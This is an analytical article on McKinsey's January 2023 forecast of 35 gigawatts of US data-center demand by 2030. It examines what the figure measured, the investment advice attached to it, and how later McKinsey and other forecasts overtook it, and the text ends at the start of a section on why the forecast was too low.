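# McKinsey's January 2023 forecast of 35 gigawatts of US data-center demand by 2030

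## What did McKinsey forecast in January 2023, and how did it reach 35 gigawatts?

A data center is a building or campus that houses servers, along with the power supply and cooling that keep them running. In January 2023, the consulting firm McKinsey & Company published *Investing in the rising data center economy* (Bangalore, Bhan and colleagues, 2023), a short article for investors in the sector. McKinsey expected US data-center demand to reach 35 gigawatts (GW) by 2030, up from 17 GW in 2022, and estimated that the United States made up roughly 40 percent of the world market. McKinsey's later forecasts for 2030 are much higher, so it matters what the first one measured and how McKinsey reached it. The article is fairly clear about what the forecast measured, but there is very little information about how McKinsey produced it.

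### What a gigawatt of demand means

"Demand" in the article means electrical power, which Bangalore and colleagues use as a stand-in for the number of servers a data center can house. Power is the rate at which energy is used, and a gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts. The total energy used over a period is usually measured in terawatt-hours (TWh) at national scale. A year has 8,760 hours, so a constant draw of 1 GW adds up to 8.76 TWh a year. At that rate, 17 GW comes to about 149 TWh a year and 35 GW to about 307 TWh.

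Data centers don't run at full power around the clock, so converting their annual energy use to gigawatts of capacity is imprecise. In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory distinguish the computing equipment a facility can support from the larger grid connection its owner requests. They estimate that data centers use only about half of that connection on average, because owners build in spare capacity for failures and maintenance, but they note that this figure is poorly documented. Their central projection for 2030 is 649 TWh, which is an average of 74 GW over the year but corresponds to 148 GW of grid connections.

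A second distinction concerns what the electricity is for. The power that servers, storage and network equipment draw is the IT load. Cooling, backup systems and lighting come on top of it. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) captures the overhead: total energy use divided by the energy the computing equipment uses, so that 1.0 would mean no overhead at all. The US electricity industry's research institute, in EPRI's *Powering Intelligence* (2024), gives a recent average of about 1.6, down from 2.5 in 2007. At 1.6, a site with 10 megawatts of computing equipment draws 16 megawatts in total. (Bangalore and colleagues word the ratio the other way round, as computing power relative to the total, but the values on their own chart fit the usual definition.)

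Data centers can also be grouped by owner. An enterprise data center belongs to a company, such as a bank, that runs it for its own use. A co-location company leases space, power and cooling to tenants who bring their own equipment. A hyperscaler, such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft or Meta, runs very large data centers for cloud services or its own products. EPRI puts enterprise centers at 20 to 30 percent of US data-center load and the other two types together at 60 to 70 percent, with small server rooms and other small sites making up the rest. Hyperscalers are also among the co-location companies' biggest tenants, so a breakdown by owner doesn't show whose servers are in a building. It also doesn't show what the servers are used for.

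### What the article discloses

Bangalore and colleagues cite "McKinsey analysis" as the source for the 17 and 35 GW. The only other information they give about the number is in Exhibit 1, which charts US data-center power consumption from 2014 to 2030 and splits it among hyperscalers, co-location companies and enterprises, in gigawatts and as percentage shares. According to a footnote, demand includes power for storage, servers and networks. Exhibit 1 credits no outside source, unlike the other two exhibits, on PUE and construction spending, which credit the Uptime Institute and Synergy Research Group.

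The chart also shows four compound annual growth rates: 13.0, 11.9, 9.6 and 8.7 percent. A compound annual growth rate is the constant yearly rate that would take a quantity from its first value to its last. If total demand had grown from 17 GW in 2022 at 13.0 percent a year, it would have reached 45 GW by 2030, and at 11.9 percent it would have reached 42 GW. Both are above the forecast of 35 GW, so the two higher rates must describe either a faster-growing part of the market or a different period.

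Bangalore and colleagues give a single path to 2030, without a range, high and low cases, or a model that an outsider could rerun. They don't state how many servers the 35 GW would feed, how much power each would draw, how heavily they would be used, or how much more efficient chips would become. They also don't say whether 35 GW is what customers would want or what the industry could build, which differ when power or equipment is scarce.

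Other forecasters publish much more of their method. Smith and colleagues start with shipments of servers and specialized AI chips, then estimate how many machines are running each year from an assumed lifetime (five years for AI servers in the central case). They give each type an average power draw based on its rated maximum, idle power and workload. They add storage and network equipment, then multiply by PUE to get the total. Because they set out each step, they can change individual assumptions and report the effect. For example, raising the idle power and workload of AI servers that answer users' requests, with everything else fixed, adds about 20 percent to the 2030 total. An investment article need not meet a national laboratory's standard of disclosure, but without these steps nobody outside McKinsey can tell which assumption most affected the 35 GW figure, or how much the figure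 would have changed if that assumption were wrong.

### What can only be inferred

The footnote lists only storage, servers and networks, so the 17 and 35 GW appear to measure IT load, without cooling. Whether cooling is included affects every later comparison. At a PUE of 1.6, 35 GW of IT load would need about 56 GW of power in total.

The starting figure of 17 GW complicates this. If 17 GW of computing equipment ran at full power for a year, it would use 149 TWh, or roughly 238 TWh with cooling and other overheads. But EPRI estimates that US data centers used about 150 TWh in 2023, including overheads, and the energy series in McKinsey's *AI's power binge* gives 147 TWh for the same year. Averaged over the 8,760 hours in a year, either total comes to about 17 GW.

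The numbers can fit in two ways. The 17 GW may have been the average draw of whole facilities, including cooling, in which case the footnote is loosely worded. Or it may have been the capacity of the computing equipment, which ran at about 60 percent of its maximum on average. The second seems likelier, given the footnote and because Bangalore and colleagues define demand by the servers a data center *can* house. The match with 17 GW would then be a coincidence, but it is close enough to cast some doubt on this reading, and nothing in the article settles the question.

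It is even harder to reconstruct how McKinsey projected the line forward. The split by owner suggests that it forecast each group separately and added the results. Bangalore and colleagues mention that enterprises are moving "vast amounts of their work" to the public cloud and that hyperscalers need co-location companies to keep up with demand from their own customers, but they don't quantify either trend. McKinsey could have produced the same line by extending past growth rates, tallying planned construction, or counting expected server shipments. These methods would fail in different ways. Extending a trend would miss a new use for computing, while a tally of construction plans would include it once companies started to plan for it.

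The article's forecast of construction spending probably comes from a different model than its demand forecast. Exhibit 3 shows worldwide spending on data-center construction growing by 5.4 percent a year, to $49 billion in 2030. If demand grows at a steady rate, the capacity added each year grows at the same rate, which is more than 9 percent in McKinsey's US figures. For both forecasts to hold, either construction would have to get cheaper per gigawatt or growth outside the United States would have to be much slower. But Bangalore and colleagues report that construction costs had risen by at least 6 percent since 2020. The article does not reconcile the two forecasts, though the spending figures leave out enterprises, which may explain some of the mismatch.

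### The growth path

The growth rate itself is easy to recover. Dividing 35 by 17 gives 2.06, so the forecast was for demand to slightly more than double in eight years. The eighth root of that ratio is 1.094:

(35 / 17)^(1/8) ≈ 1.094

That is 9.4 percent a year, which the caption to Exhibit 1 rounds to "some 10 percent". The rounding makes a small difference, since growth of exactly 10 percent would have ended at 36.4 GW rather than 35 GW. Steady growth of 9.4 percent would give the following levels of demand, shown with the energy each would use if sustained all year.

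| Year | Implied demand (GW) | Energy if running all year (TWh) |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17.0 | 149 |
| 2023 | 18.6 | 163 |
| 2024 | 20.4 | 178 |
| 2025 | 22.3 | 195 |
| 2026 | 24.4 | 214 |
| 2027 | 26.7 | 234 |
| 2028 | 29.2 | 256 |
| 2029 | 32.0 | 280 |
| 2030 | 35.0 | 307 |

The values for the years between the endpoints are calculated from the two published figures, and actual growth would have been less steady. They are useful mainly for checking the forecast before 2030. Demand well above 20 GW in 2024, or 22 GW in 2025, would have suggested that the forecast was too low. Because the growth compounds, the annual increase rises from 1.6 GW in 2023 to 3.0 GW in 2030.

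McKinsey's forecast looked large at the time. Jonathan Schildkraut, a former research analyst who had followed the industry since 2003, wrote one of the first published reactions, Compass Datacenters' *Data Center Demand Forecast*, in late January 2023. Schildkraut took the figures to run from the end of 2022 to the end of 2030, an increase of 18 GW in the United States. Dividing that by the 40 percent US share gave 45 GW worldwide, or about 5.6 GW a year, which Schildkraut called "absolutely HUGE". According to the same report, the world had taken up 300 to 350 megawatts of new capacity a year in 2006 and 2007, and Schildkraut's own long-range estimate, made around 2018, had been just over 2 GW a year from 2024. The worldwide figure is less certain than the American one because it assumes the US share stays at 40 percent until 2030. Bangalore and colleagues gave 40 percent only as the current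 share, and Schildkraut expected growth to shift abroad in the longer run.

In May 2024, more than a year after McKinsey's forecast, EPRI published four scenarios for US data-center electricity use, with yearly growth of 3.7, 5, 10 and 15 percent. It still labeled the 10 percent case "high growth" and described it as consistent with a McKinsey estimate. The 3.7 percent case, which was much slower growth than McKinsey had forecast, came from a projection of the industry's finances that the data company Statista had issued before ChatGPT was released.

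### Before or after ChatGPT

The McKinsey article is dated January 2023, but its forecast seems to predate the generative AI boom that began when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. All three exhibits bear the year 2022. The most recent source in the footnotes is a trade-press story of 22 November 2022 about bidders for the data-center company Global Switch. Bangalore and colleagues also mention a heatwave that had disrupted Google and Oracle facilities in Europe "this past summer", meaning the summer of 2022. The analysis was almost certainly done in 2022, so the figure for that year must have been an estimate. Someone at McKinsey could have looked at the forecast again in December, but nothing in the text suggests it, and a few weeks of ChatGPT would have offered little evidence about electricity anyway.

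Artificial intelligence does come up, in minor roles. Hyperscalers such as Google were using machine learning to direct cooling to where servers most needed it, and Bangalore and colleagues report that early adopters had cut PUE by 20 to 30 percent this way. Similar software balanced the load on backup power units. In the pages on edge computing, which means placing small data centers close to users, they ask how to bring AI capabilities to such sites. So where AI touches electricity use at all, it appears as a way to save some. The article has nothing on training large models or on the power that chatbots would need. Its nearest approach is a remark that more powerful chips were raising rack density, the power drawn by one cabinet of servers, to as much as 20 to 30 kilowatts in specialized settings. (The online version of McKinsey's *Investing in the rising data center economy* now includes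 a notice for a webinar on computing power "amid the AI boom". That is a later addition.)

The timing explains why McKinsey didn't mention generative AI by name. It's a weaker explanation for why McKinsey didn't list AI as a source of demand, because people in the industry had been trying to estimate that demand for years. According to Compass Datacenters, Schildkraut's long-range figure from around 2018 already included an allowance for the extra computing that AI and machine learning might require. McKinsey may have included a similar allowance in its hyperscaler figure, but we can't tell from only the totals and the split by owner.

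## What did the article advise investors to do, and how has the advice held up?

The 35 GW forecast mainly supported an argument about where investors should put their money. At the time, most of them were buying data centers outright. Bangalore and colleagues counted 209 data-center deals in 2021, worth more than $48 billion, up from $34 billion the year before. There were another 87 deals, worth $24 billion, in the first half of 2022. Private equity firms, which buy companies with money pooled from large investors, accounted for 42 percent of deal value from 2015 to 2018 and more than 90 percent in the first half of 2022.

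Bangalore and colleagues thought investing in data centers would get harder because interest rates were rising and the few companies still for sale were expensive relative to their earnings. They suggested that investors look at data-center suppliers in four areas: carbon-free power, cooling and energy efficiency, prefabricated construction, and edge computing. They still said data centers themselves "remain an option".

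The advice is hard to judge because Bangalore and colleagues gave no expected returns and recommended no particular companies. Their reasons for it are easier to check.

### The warning about co-location

The hyperscalers that rent from co-location companies also build their own data centers. Bangalore and colleagues reported that these customers were signing shorter contracts and pushing for better terms, which squeezed co-location companies' margins. Co-location companies might become developers that construct buildings for others to run, and real-estate companies could compete with them for that work.

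Rents rose instead. McKinsey's *AI power*, from 2024, reports that co-location prices fell in most of the main US markets from 2014 to 2020, then rose by an average of 35 percent between 2020 and 2023. Some of that increase probably came before the January 2023 article, so bargaining power may already have been shifting toward landlords when McKinsey gave its warning. By 2024, less than 1 percent of data-center space in Northern Virginia, the largest cluster in the world, was vacant, and landlords had already leased out the new capacity due over the following two to three years. The property-services company JLL, in its *2026 Global Data Center Outlook* (2026), puts occupancy at 97 percent worldwide and expects "significant rent growth" through 2030. JLL earns money from this market, so its outlook for rents deserves some caution, but occupancy that high would be hard to explain if tenants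 had more bargaining power than landlords.

Higher rents don't necessarily mean higher margins, because building and borrowing costs rose too. Investors who already owned data centers and could raise rents as leases ended were best placed to gain. Private equity firms had been buying roughly this kind of data center before 2023.

### Cooling

Bangalore and colleagues put cooling at about 40 percent of a data center's energy use. Cooling also limits how closely servers can be packed, and so how much computing fits in a building. They expected hotter summers, pressure to cut emissions, and more powerful computers to create demand for better cooling. More powerful computers mattered far more than they seem to have expected. Their figure for the densest racks was 20 to 30 kilowatts (kW).

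In 2024, McKinsey reported that the *average* rack's power use had risen from 8 to 17 kW in two years. A rack of servers built around the GB200, then the latest AI chip from the US designer Nvidia, might need up to 120 kW. Air cooling generally works only up to about 50 kW. For Nvidia's next system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin*, give 180 to 220 kW per rack, which is six to eleven times the 2023 article's figure. In July, *NVIDIA ramps up Vera Rubin AI system for cloud giants* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and the AI cloud company CoreWeave were already running these racks. The racks have no fans, and liquid cools every chip and networking component (Parker, 2026, *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*, on Nvidia's blog).

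Most data centers still run at much lower rack densities. In a 2026 Uptime Institute survey of operators, 69 percent said their most common rack density was below 10 kW, and only 3 percent said it was 50 kW or more. Surveys by AFCOM, an association of data-center professionals, gave higher figures. Their average rose from 7 kW in 2021 to 16 kW in 2025 and 27 kW in 2026, according to Upsite's *What is Going on with Rack Density?* The results differ partly because Uptime asked for the most common density rather than the average. Uptime's survey also gives small and huge sites equal weight, so a few companies with enormous AI sites could buy most of the world's liquid-cooling equipment without changing the result much. Those companies' orders matter more to someone investing in cooling than the density of a typical server room does.

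One deal fits the advice very closely. According to The Texas Lawbook, the investment firm KKR bought CoolIT Systems, which makes liquid cooling for data centers, in May 2023, four months after the article appeared. In March 2026, KKR agreed to sell it to the water-treatment company Ecolab for $4.75 billion. *Kirkland Advises KKR and CoolIT on $4.75 Billion Agreement to Sell CoolIT* (2026), a press release from KKR's lawyers, Kirkland & Ellis, puts the proceeds at about 15 times KKR's original equity investment. One very successful deal is weak evidence of how cooling investments did on average.

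An investor who followed the advice on cooling could still have missed most of the growth by putting the money into immersion cooling, the example Bangalore and colleagues used repeatedly. Immersion cooling submerges whole servers in fluid, and McKinsey wrote in 2024 that its adoption had been slow and mostly limited to cryptocurrency mining. The most widely used liquid system instead pumps coolant through metal plates that sit directly on the chips. Vera Rubin racks also use such plates.

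The article's complaint that progress on energy efficiency had stalled still looks right. *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) describes average PUE as "still inching toward 1.5".

### Carbon-free power

Bangalore and colleagues' advice on power started from the hyperscalers' promise to use only carbon-free energy by 2030. Data-center owners were signing power purchase agreements, long-term contracts to buy the output of wind or solar farms. But that output varies with the weather and time of day, so fossil fuels often fill the gaps. Some newer contracts used stored energy to match consumption with clean supply hour by hour, but they were expensive. Electricity from a combination of wind, solar and lithium-ion batteries typically cost more than $200 per megawatt-hour. Bangalore and colleagues saw an opportunity for investors to pool the demand of smaller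 data centers, build renewable plants for groups of them, or back technologies such as geothermal energy.

By 2026, the more urgent problem was getting enough electricity of any kind. JLL puts the average wait for a grid connection in the main data-center markets at more than four years, so many companies plan to generate power on site. In a 2025 survey included in McKinsey's *Powering AI* (2026), 65 percent of North American power industry leaders expected to deploy some form of on-site power. Nearly 60 percent expected to have permanent on-site generation by 2030, even once the grid was available. Among those planning on-site power, 64 percent expected to rely on natural gas.

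These are plans, and companies may drop some of them. McKinsey says the hyperscalers haven't abandoned their clean-energy pledges, and JLL reports that some of the largest tenants dislike gas. But Bangalore and colleagues treated electricity as something a data center could buy, and mostly considered how clean and expensive it would be. They didn't discuss waiting years for a connection. A company that loses revenue with every month of delay may prefer a gas turbine it can get sooner to a cleaner supply.

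Other parts of the advice have held up better. JLL finds that some operators now fund their own generation rather than relying only on purchase agreements, a trend that Bangalore and colleagues had seen starting. McKinsey expects solar with batteries to keep growing because it is cheap and quick to install. Investors in geothermal energy will probably have to wait much longer, since McKinsey doesn't expect the newer kind to add much capacity before the mid-2030s. Most private equity funds don't hold an investment that long.

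### Prefabricated and modular construction

Prefabrication means making parts of a building in a factory and delivering them ready to install. A module is a self-contained unit, such as a complete electrical room, that workers connect on site. Bangalore and colleagues expected demand for prefabrication and modules to grow because construction workers were scarce and materials were expensive. They cited a 45-megawatt data center in Europe where prefabrication had cut costs by 20 percent and construction time by about 35 percent, from 17 months to 11.

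The time saving has held up well. In *The Wild Wild West Of LEGO Datacenters*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Bontigui, Wen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) checked suppliers' claims by building their own estimate from the parts of a project. They found that modular construction shortens the building period by about 36 percent, or seven to nine months. The cost saving was about 8 percent per megawatt, much smaller than in the European example. McKinsey chose that one project as an illustration, so it was never likely to be typical in both time and cost.

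Adoption is also widespread, although the numbers depend on what counts as modular. Bontigui and colleagues track more than 61 GW of capacity, at over 1,000 sites, that uses some form of modular construction. Their definition includes electrical equipment that arrives already mounted on a frame, which they describe as standard for every operator, so the 61 GW is not a total for factory-built data centers. McKinsey's *Scaling bigger, faster, cheaper data centers with smarter designs* reports a survey in which prefabricated and modular products make up 40 to 60 percent of a data center's parts on average. Meta has gone further than most with fabric-covered halls on aluminum frames in Ohio. It announced them in July 2025, and eight were standing by April 2026, though the power and cooling for such halls still take longer.

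The shortage of workers seems to have been the main reason for this, as Bangalore and colleagues anticipated. Bontigui and colleagues report that the developer Crusoe raised wages by 30 percent to attract workers to its AI campus in Abilene, Texas, which needed more than 9,000 of them at its peak. Suppliers have gained too. Bontigui and colleagues estimate that the equipment maker Vertiv can sell about $7 million of products per megawatt with its modular designs, up from about $3.5 million. But Vertiv is a large, established company, and Bangalore and colleagues had been more interested in helping small manufacturers grow.

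### Edge computing

The article argued for small data centers near users because some applications, such as self-driving cars, need very fast responses. Moving large amounts of data to a distant cloud also costs money, and some privacy laws require companies to keep data close to where it originated. Bangalore and colleagues cited a projection by the market-research firm IDC that spending on edge computing would rise from $176 billion in 2022 to $274 billion in 2025. Those totals include hardware, software and services, so they give little idea of how many small data centers anyone would need. The article nevertheless recommended investing in urban real estate for such sites and in the technology to run them.

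The AI boom mostly produced the opposite kind of building. McKinsey wrote in 2024 that a 30-megawatt data center had been considered large ten years earlier, but 200 megawatts was now normal. Training an AI model doesn't require a fast connection to users, so companies were building training sites in places like Indiana, Iowa and Wyoming, where power was easier to get. Bontigui and colleagues report that one phase of a campus the developer QTS is building in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, totals 420 megawatts.

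Most of the new growth was outside edge computing, though demand for edge computing did not necessarily shrink. That demand may still grow. JLL expects inference (running trained models to answer users' requests) to overtake training in 2027 and to bring more regional and edge sites with it, but says this depends on applications "that don't yet exist at scale". For now, edge computing looks like the weakest of the four recommendations.

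### The $49 billion construction forecast

Bangalore and colleagues used Synergy Research Group's forecast of worldwide construction spending to show how much building was coming. The forecast rises from $32 billion in 2022 to $49 billion in 2030, when co-location companies account for $36 billion and hyperscalers for $13 billion. The law firm White & Case (2024) later reprinted the chart with its footnote, which says the figures exclude enterprise spending and capital spending outside construction, "such as equipment".

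Schildkraut objected to the figures within weeks. In his piece for Compass Datacenters, he added up Synergy's forecast for the eight years to 2030, which came to $338 billion, and divided it by the 45 GW of worldwide growth that he had derived from McKinsey's demand forecast. The result was $7.5 million per megawatt. Schildkraut thought this was about right for 2019 but too low after the pandemic, with high inflation and intense competition for land, power and equipment. He suggested $10 million, which would bring the total to more than $56 billion a year. (The division is a little loose, because the 45 GW includes enterprise data centers and the $338 billion doesn't.)

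Later data support him. According to JLL, the average cost of building a data center worldwide rose from $7.7 million per megawatt in 2020 to $10.7 million in 2025, and JLL forecasts $11.3 million for 2026. These figures cover the shell and core of the building. Fitting it out with computing equipment for AI can cost tenants up to $25 million more per megawatt.

The larger error was in how much would be built. McKinsey's 2026 forecast has the United States adding about 84 GW of IT load by 2030. At JLL's figure of $11.3 million per megawatt, that would cost about $950 billion, or $190 billion a year over five years, nearly four times Synergy's figure for the whole world in 2030. The comparison is rough, since JLL's cost is a global average and may include power and cooling equipment that Synergy left out. But even JLL's more modest forecast of 97 GW of new capacity worldwide between 2025 and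 2030 implies about $220 billion a year at the same cost. GlobalData's *Data Center Construction Outlook to 2030*, which covers 31 national markets, estimates construction output at $150.8 billion in 2025 and $318.6 billion in 2030. Synergy's chart shows just $39 billion for 2025, though their definitions may differ too.

A much larger figure has since become common in discussions of data-center spending. McKinsey's *The cost of compute*, from April 2025, estimates that data centers will require $6.7 trillion of investment worldwide by 2030, including $5.2 trillion for AI. This total isn't comparable to the $49 billion, because most of it isn't for construction. About 60 percent of the AI spending goes to chips and other computing hardware, 25 percent to power, cooling and electrical equipment, and 15 percent to land, materials and site work.

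In that breakdown, power and cooling take a larger share than land and buildings, as Bangalore and colleagues' argument for investing in suppliers would suggest. But computing hardware takes by far the largest share, and they left it out of their four areas despite listing it as a main component of a data center. Hyperscalers' total capital spending, much of it on such hardware, grew by about 50 percent a year from 2022 to 2026, according to McKinsey, or roughly fivefold overall. The omission may have had more to do with the article's readers than with its forecast, since private equity and infrastructure funds don't usually invest in large, publicly traded chip companies.

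## How soon was the forecast out of date?

In September 2024, 20 months after publishing the 35 GW forecast, McKinsey replaced it with one more than twice as high. US demand probably passed 35 GW in 2025, five years early, though the date depends on what the gigawatts measure. Meanwhile, property firms, trade publications and investors kept quoting the old figure, sometimes without knowing where it came from.

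### Who used the figure

In a January 2023 piece for Compass Datacenters, Schildkraut calculated that the forecast implied 2.8 times as much new capacity worldwide each year as his own long-range estimate. He recalled that people laughed in 2016 when he predicted that the world would take up 800 megawatts of new capacity the following year. By 2018 cloud computing had grown so much faster than he expected that he raised his estimate to an average of 1.2 gigawatts a year through 2023. Perhaps because of that experience, he took McKinsey's number as a sign of how much money developers would need and didn't argue that it was too high.

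A year later the figure was still in use. NAIOP's *Data center real estate challenges and opportunities in the digital age*, an article in a commercial real-estate magazine from the winter of 2023–24, credited McKinsey but left out that the forecast covered only the United States. In January 2024, the property firm Newmark's *2023 U.S. Data Center Market Overview & Market Clusters* gave the same 17 and 35 GW without naming a source. The source was almost certainly McKinsey, because both numbers and both years match. Elsewhere in the publication, Newmark also credits McKinsey with a comparison from the January 2023 article, that a hyperscaler's data center can use as much power as 80,000 households.

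Newmark put the forecast on a page about AI, directly after a remark that AI's impact on the industry was "still in very early innings". Newmark didn't quite claim that AI would cause the growth, but trade reporters treated the forecast, which almost certainly predated ChatGPT, as an estimate of AI's effect. DatacenterDynamics reported that demand for AI-ready racks would drive US consumption to 35 GW. GlobeSt also attributed the growth to AI, and it called the forecast Newmark's own.

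Newmark itself expected AI racks to need 40 to 60 kW each, compared with 10 to 14 kW in hyperscalers' existing data centers. If companies were going to install large numbers of these racks, a forecast from before the AI boom was probably too low.

EPRI treated the figure more cautiously, as one input among several. The McKinsey estimate behind its 10 percent scenario is very likely the January 2023 article. EPRI's reference list gives the right title and describes where to find the article, but it gives the year as 2022 and names three authors who didn't write it. McKinsey's PDF credits Bangalore and colleagues and is dated January 2023. EPRI surveyed its sources as of November 2023, six months before it published. In the 10 percent scenario, data centers use 296 TWh in 2030, slightly less than a constant demand of 35 GW would use in a year.

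McKinsey's forecast of 35 GW wasn't unusual for the time. POWER magazine's *How much power will data centers consume* lists a June 2024 forecast by the research firm Rystad Energy of 307 TWh in 2030, equivalent to 35 GW running all year, although in April Goldman Sachs had already forecast 455 TWh. EPRI has since moved well above that level. According to *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid, 2026), EPRI's 2026 range for data centers' share of US electricity in 2030 is 9 to 17 percent. Its 2024 "high growth" scenario was 6.8 percent.

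The investment firm Apollo was still using the 35 GW forecast in October 2024, a month after McKinsey replaced it. Apollo's *US data center energy demand* adds 18 GW to the 17 GW of 2022 and compares the increase to three New York Cities. Apollo's chief economist cited both McKinsey's article and the DatacenterDynamics story about Newmark. Both seem to go back to the same McKinsey analysis, though a reader could easily have taken them for two estimates that agreed. By August 2025, Apollo's *Data center energy demand will grow* (2025) had switched to McKinsey's newer forecast.

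### McKinsey's own revisions

| Published | Starting level | Forecast for 2030 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | 17 GW in 2022 | 35 GW | 9.4% |
| September 2024 | 25 GW in 2024 | more than 80 GW | about 21% |
| Mid-2026 | about 37 GW in 2025 (inferred) | 121 GW of IT load | about 27% |

In September 2024, McKinsey's *How data centers and the energy sector can sate AI's hunger for power* forecast that the United States would add more than 50 GW by 2030. That increase alone was larger than the 35 GW total in McKinsey's January 2023 forecast. The report named AI as the most important of the new technologies behind the growth.

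The starting level was also higher than the 2023 forecast implied. At that forecast's growth rate, demand wouldn't have reached 25 GW until 2026. If McKinsey was still measuring the same thing, demand was about two years ahead of the original path less than two years after the article came out.

McKinsey may have raised its forecast before September 2024. It credits the yearly energy figures that accompany that month's forecast to its *Global Energy Perspective 2023*, dated 18 October 2023, and to further "McKinsey analysis". *AI's power binge*, which reprints those figures, describes even the 2023 value as a projection, which is consistent with a model built that year. If the October 2023 work already included the 606 TWh figure for 2030, the 35 GW forecast was out of date after only nine months. But the later analysis could have changed that figure, so September 2024 is the safer date.

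McKinsey kept its new forecast for about a year. A chart from its article of 8 August 2025, reprinted in White & Case (2025), still showed data centers' share of US power demand rising from 5.2 percent in 2025 to 11.7 percent in 2030. In October 2025, McKinsey put growth in US data-center power demand at 25 percent a year between 2022 and 2030. At that rate, the original 17 GW would grow to about 101 GW by 2030.

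The 37 GW in the table comes from two other numbers in the mid-2026 forecast. McKinsey expects about 84 GW of new IT load by 2030, which leaves 37 GW of the 121 GW total. Working backward from 121 GW at 27 percent a year gives nearly the same answer, if the starting year is 2025:

121 / 1.27^5 ≈ 36.6

Demand at the start of the growth period would be 29 GW if the period began in 2024 and 47 GW if it began in 2026, so only 2025 fits. McKinsey rounded the growth rate, but any rate from 26.5 to 27.5 percent puts 2025 demand between 35.9 and 37.4 GW. By McKinsey's latest figures, US data-center demand had passed 35 GW by 2025.

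Some of the increase from 25 GW in 2024 to 37 GW in 2025 is probably a change in what McKinsey counted. It would mean growth of nearly 50 percent in a year. At 27 percent, the annual rate McKinsey expects from 2025 onward, 25 GW would have grown to only 32 GW. McKinsey specified IT load in 2026, but in 2024 it wrote only of "demand". If the earlier figure included cooling, the increase in power demand from computing equipment would be even larger and harder to believe.

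Energy estimates also make such a jump look doubtful. In September 2024, McKinsey projected that US data centers would use 224 TWh in 2025 and 292 TWh in 2026. The growth rates that Smith and colleagues published in June 2026 imply about 234 and 302 TWh, less than 5 percent more in either year. So energy use seems to have stayed close to the 2024 projection, while McKinsey's gigawatt figures rose well above it. Companies could have installed servers much faster than they put them to use, which would explain part of the gap, but a simpler explanation would be that McKinsey counted capacity more broadly.

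### When did demand pass 35 GW?

McKinsey's original 35 GW forecast went out of date in 2025 if, as is most likely, it referred to the capacity of computing equipment. Most other estimates cover annual energy use, including cooling, so converting them to gigawatts gives average power draw rather than capacity.

Smith and colleagues estimate that US data centers used 192 TWh of electricity in 2024. 451 Research, part of S&P Global, gives a much higher estimate of 366 TWh for 2025 in S&P Global Energy's *2026 US Data Centers and Energy Report*. The table converts these estimates and McKinsey's figures to gigawatts.

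| Measure and source | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Passes 35 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT capacity (McKinsey, 2026) | – | 37 | 47 | 2025 |
| "Demand" (McKinsey, 2024) | 25 | 30 | 37 | 2026 |
| Average draw with cooling (S&P Global Energy) | – | 41.8 | – | by 2025 |
| Average draw with cooling (Smith and colleagues) | 21.9 | 26.7 | 34.5 | around the end of 2026 |
| Average draw with cooling (McKinsey, 2024) | 20.3 | 25.6 | 33.3 | around the end of 2026 |
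| Average draw of computing equipment only (Smith and colleagues) | 15.1 | 18.6 | 24.3 | 2028 |
| Grid connections (Smith and colleagues) | 44 | 53 | 69 | 2023 or earlier |

The values for 2026 are projections, and several others come from assuming steady growth between published figures. Estimates for past years can also change. Smith and colleagues lowered their laboratory's earlier figures for 2023 and 2024, mainly because newer data showed fewer shipments of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing.

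The 2028 date is the latest in the table because it is based on average use instead of capacity and leaves out cooling. Smith and colleagues put average PUE at 1.45 in 2024, falling to 1.36 in 2030, so computing equipment drew about 15 GW of the 22 GW total in 2024. If McKinsey's 35 GW meant average use without cooling, its forecast date was still two years too late.

The forecast went out of date earliest if demand is measured by the capacity of data centers' grid connections. Smith and colleagues assume that data centers use 50 percent of that capacity, which puts connections at about 38 GW in 2023. McKinsey can't have been measuring connections, since its starting figure for 2022 was only 17 GW. But people often describe data centers by connection size, and anyone who compares those numbers with the 35 GW will conclude that the forecast was wrong almost as soon as it appeared.

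The 35 GW could also mean the total power that facilities draw at full load. In McKinsey's 2026 forecast, 84 GW of new IT load needs about 120 GW of power in total. At the same ratio, 35 GW of total power would support about 25 GW of IT load. If McKinsey's figure of 25 GW for 2024 was IT load, the United States had reached that level by then.

The gap between S&P's estimate and Smith and colleagues' is harder to explain, since both are annual energy totals. S&P's figure for 2025 is 56 percent higher. Smith and colleagues exclude cryptocurrency mining, while S&P's coverage is unclear from its summary. Different assumptions about how hard AI servers work could explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it. In Smith and colleagues' model, assuming that the servers work harder adds only about 20 percent to the total even in 2030, when AI servers make up a much larger share of it.

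S&P's figure of 366 TWh for 2025 also fits poorly with earlier estimates. According to Smith and colleagues, several organizations, including EPRI and Goldman Sachs, broadly agreed that US data centers used 150 to 200 TWh in 2023. Their use would have had to grow by at least 80 percent in two years to reach S&P's figure. It seems more likely that S&P counts more facilities, so its figure is weak evidence that average draw passed 35 GW as early as 2025.

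McKinsey's own conversions between gigawatts and energy also vary. Latitude Media's *Europe is squarely in its AI load growth era* covers a McKinsey forecast of 35 GW for Europe in 2030, the same figure as the old US forecast. McKinsey expected that capacity to use a little over 150 TWh a year, an average draw of about half the stated capacity. For the United States, the article gives 80 GW and 606 TWh, an average draw of about 86 percent. If 35 GW of US demand is converted at the European ratio, it equals roughly the energy that American data centers already used in 2023. The US ratio gives about 265 TWh, which they would reach in 2026.

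Comparing growth instead of levels avoids most of these problems, because it only requires that each source count the same things from year to year. McKinsey's original forecast put 2030 demand at 1.88 times its 2023 level. In McKinsey's later energy series, which starts at 147 TWh in 2023, data centers' energy use reaches that multiple in 2026. In Smith and colleagues' series, which starts at about 168 TWh, it does so in 2027. Growth that McKinsey had expected to take seven years would take three or four.

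## Why was the forecast too low, and are later ones more reliable?

Judging by the numbers, McKinsey's forecast was very likely too low because it left out AI, rather than because it underestimated how fast existing uses of data centers would grow. Later forecasters all include AI, but they disagree widely about how much there will be.

### Slow growth or a missing use?

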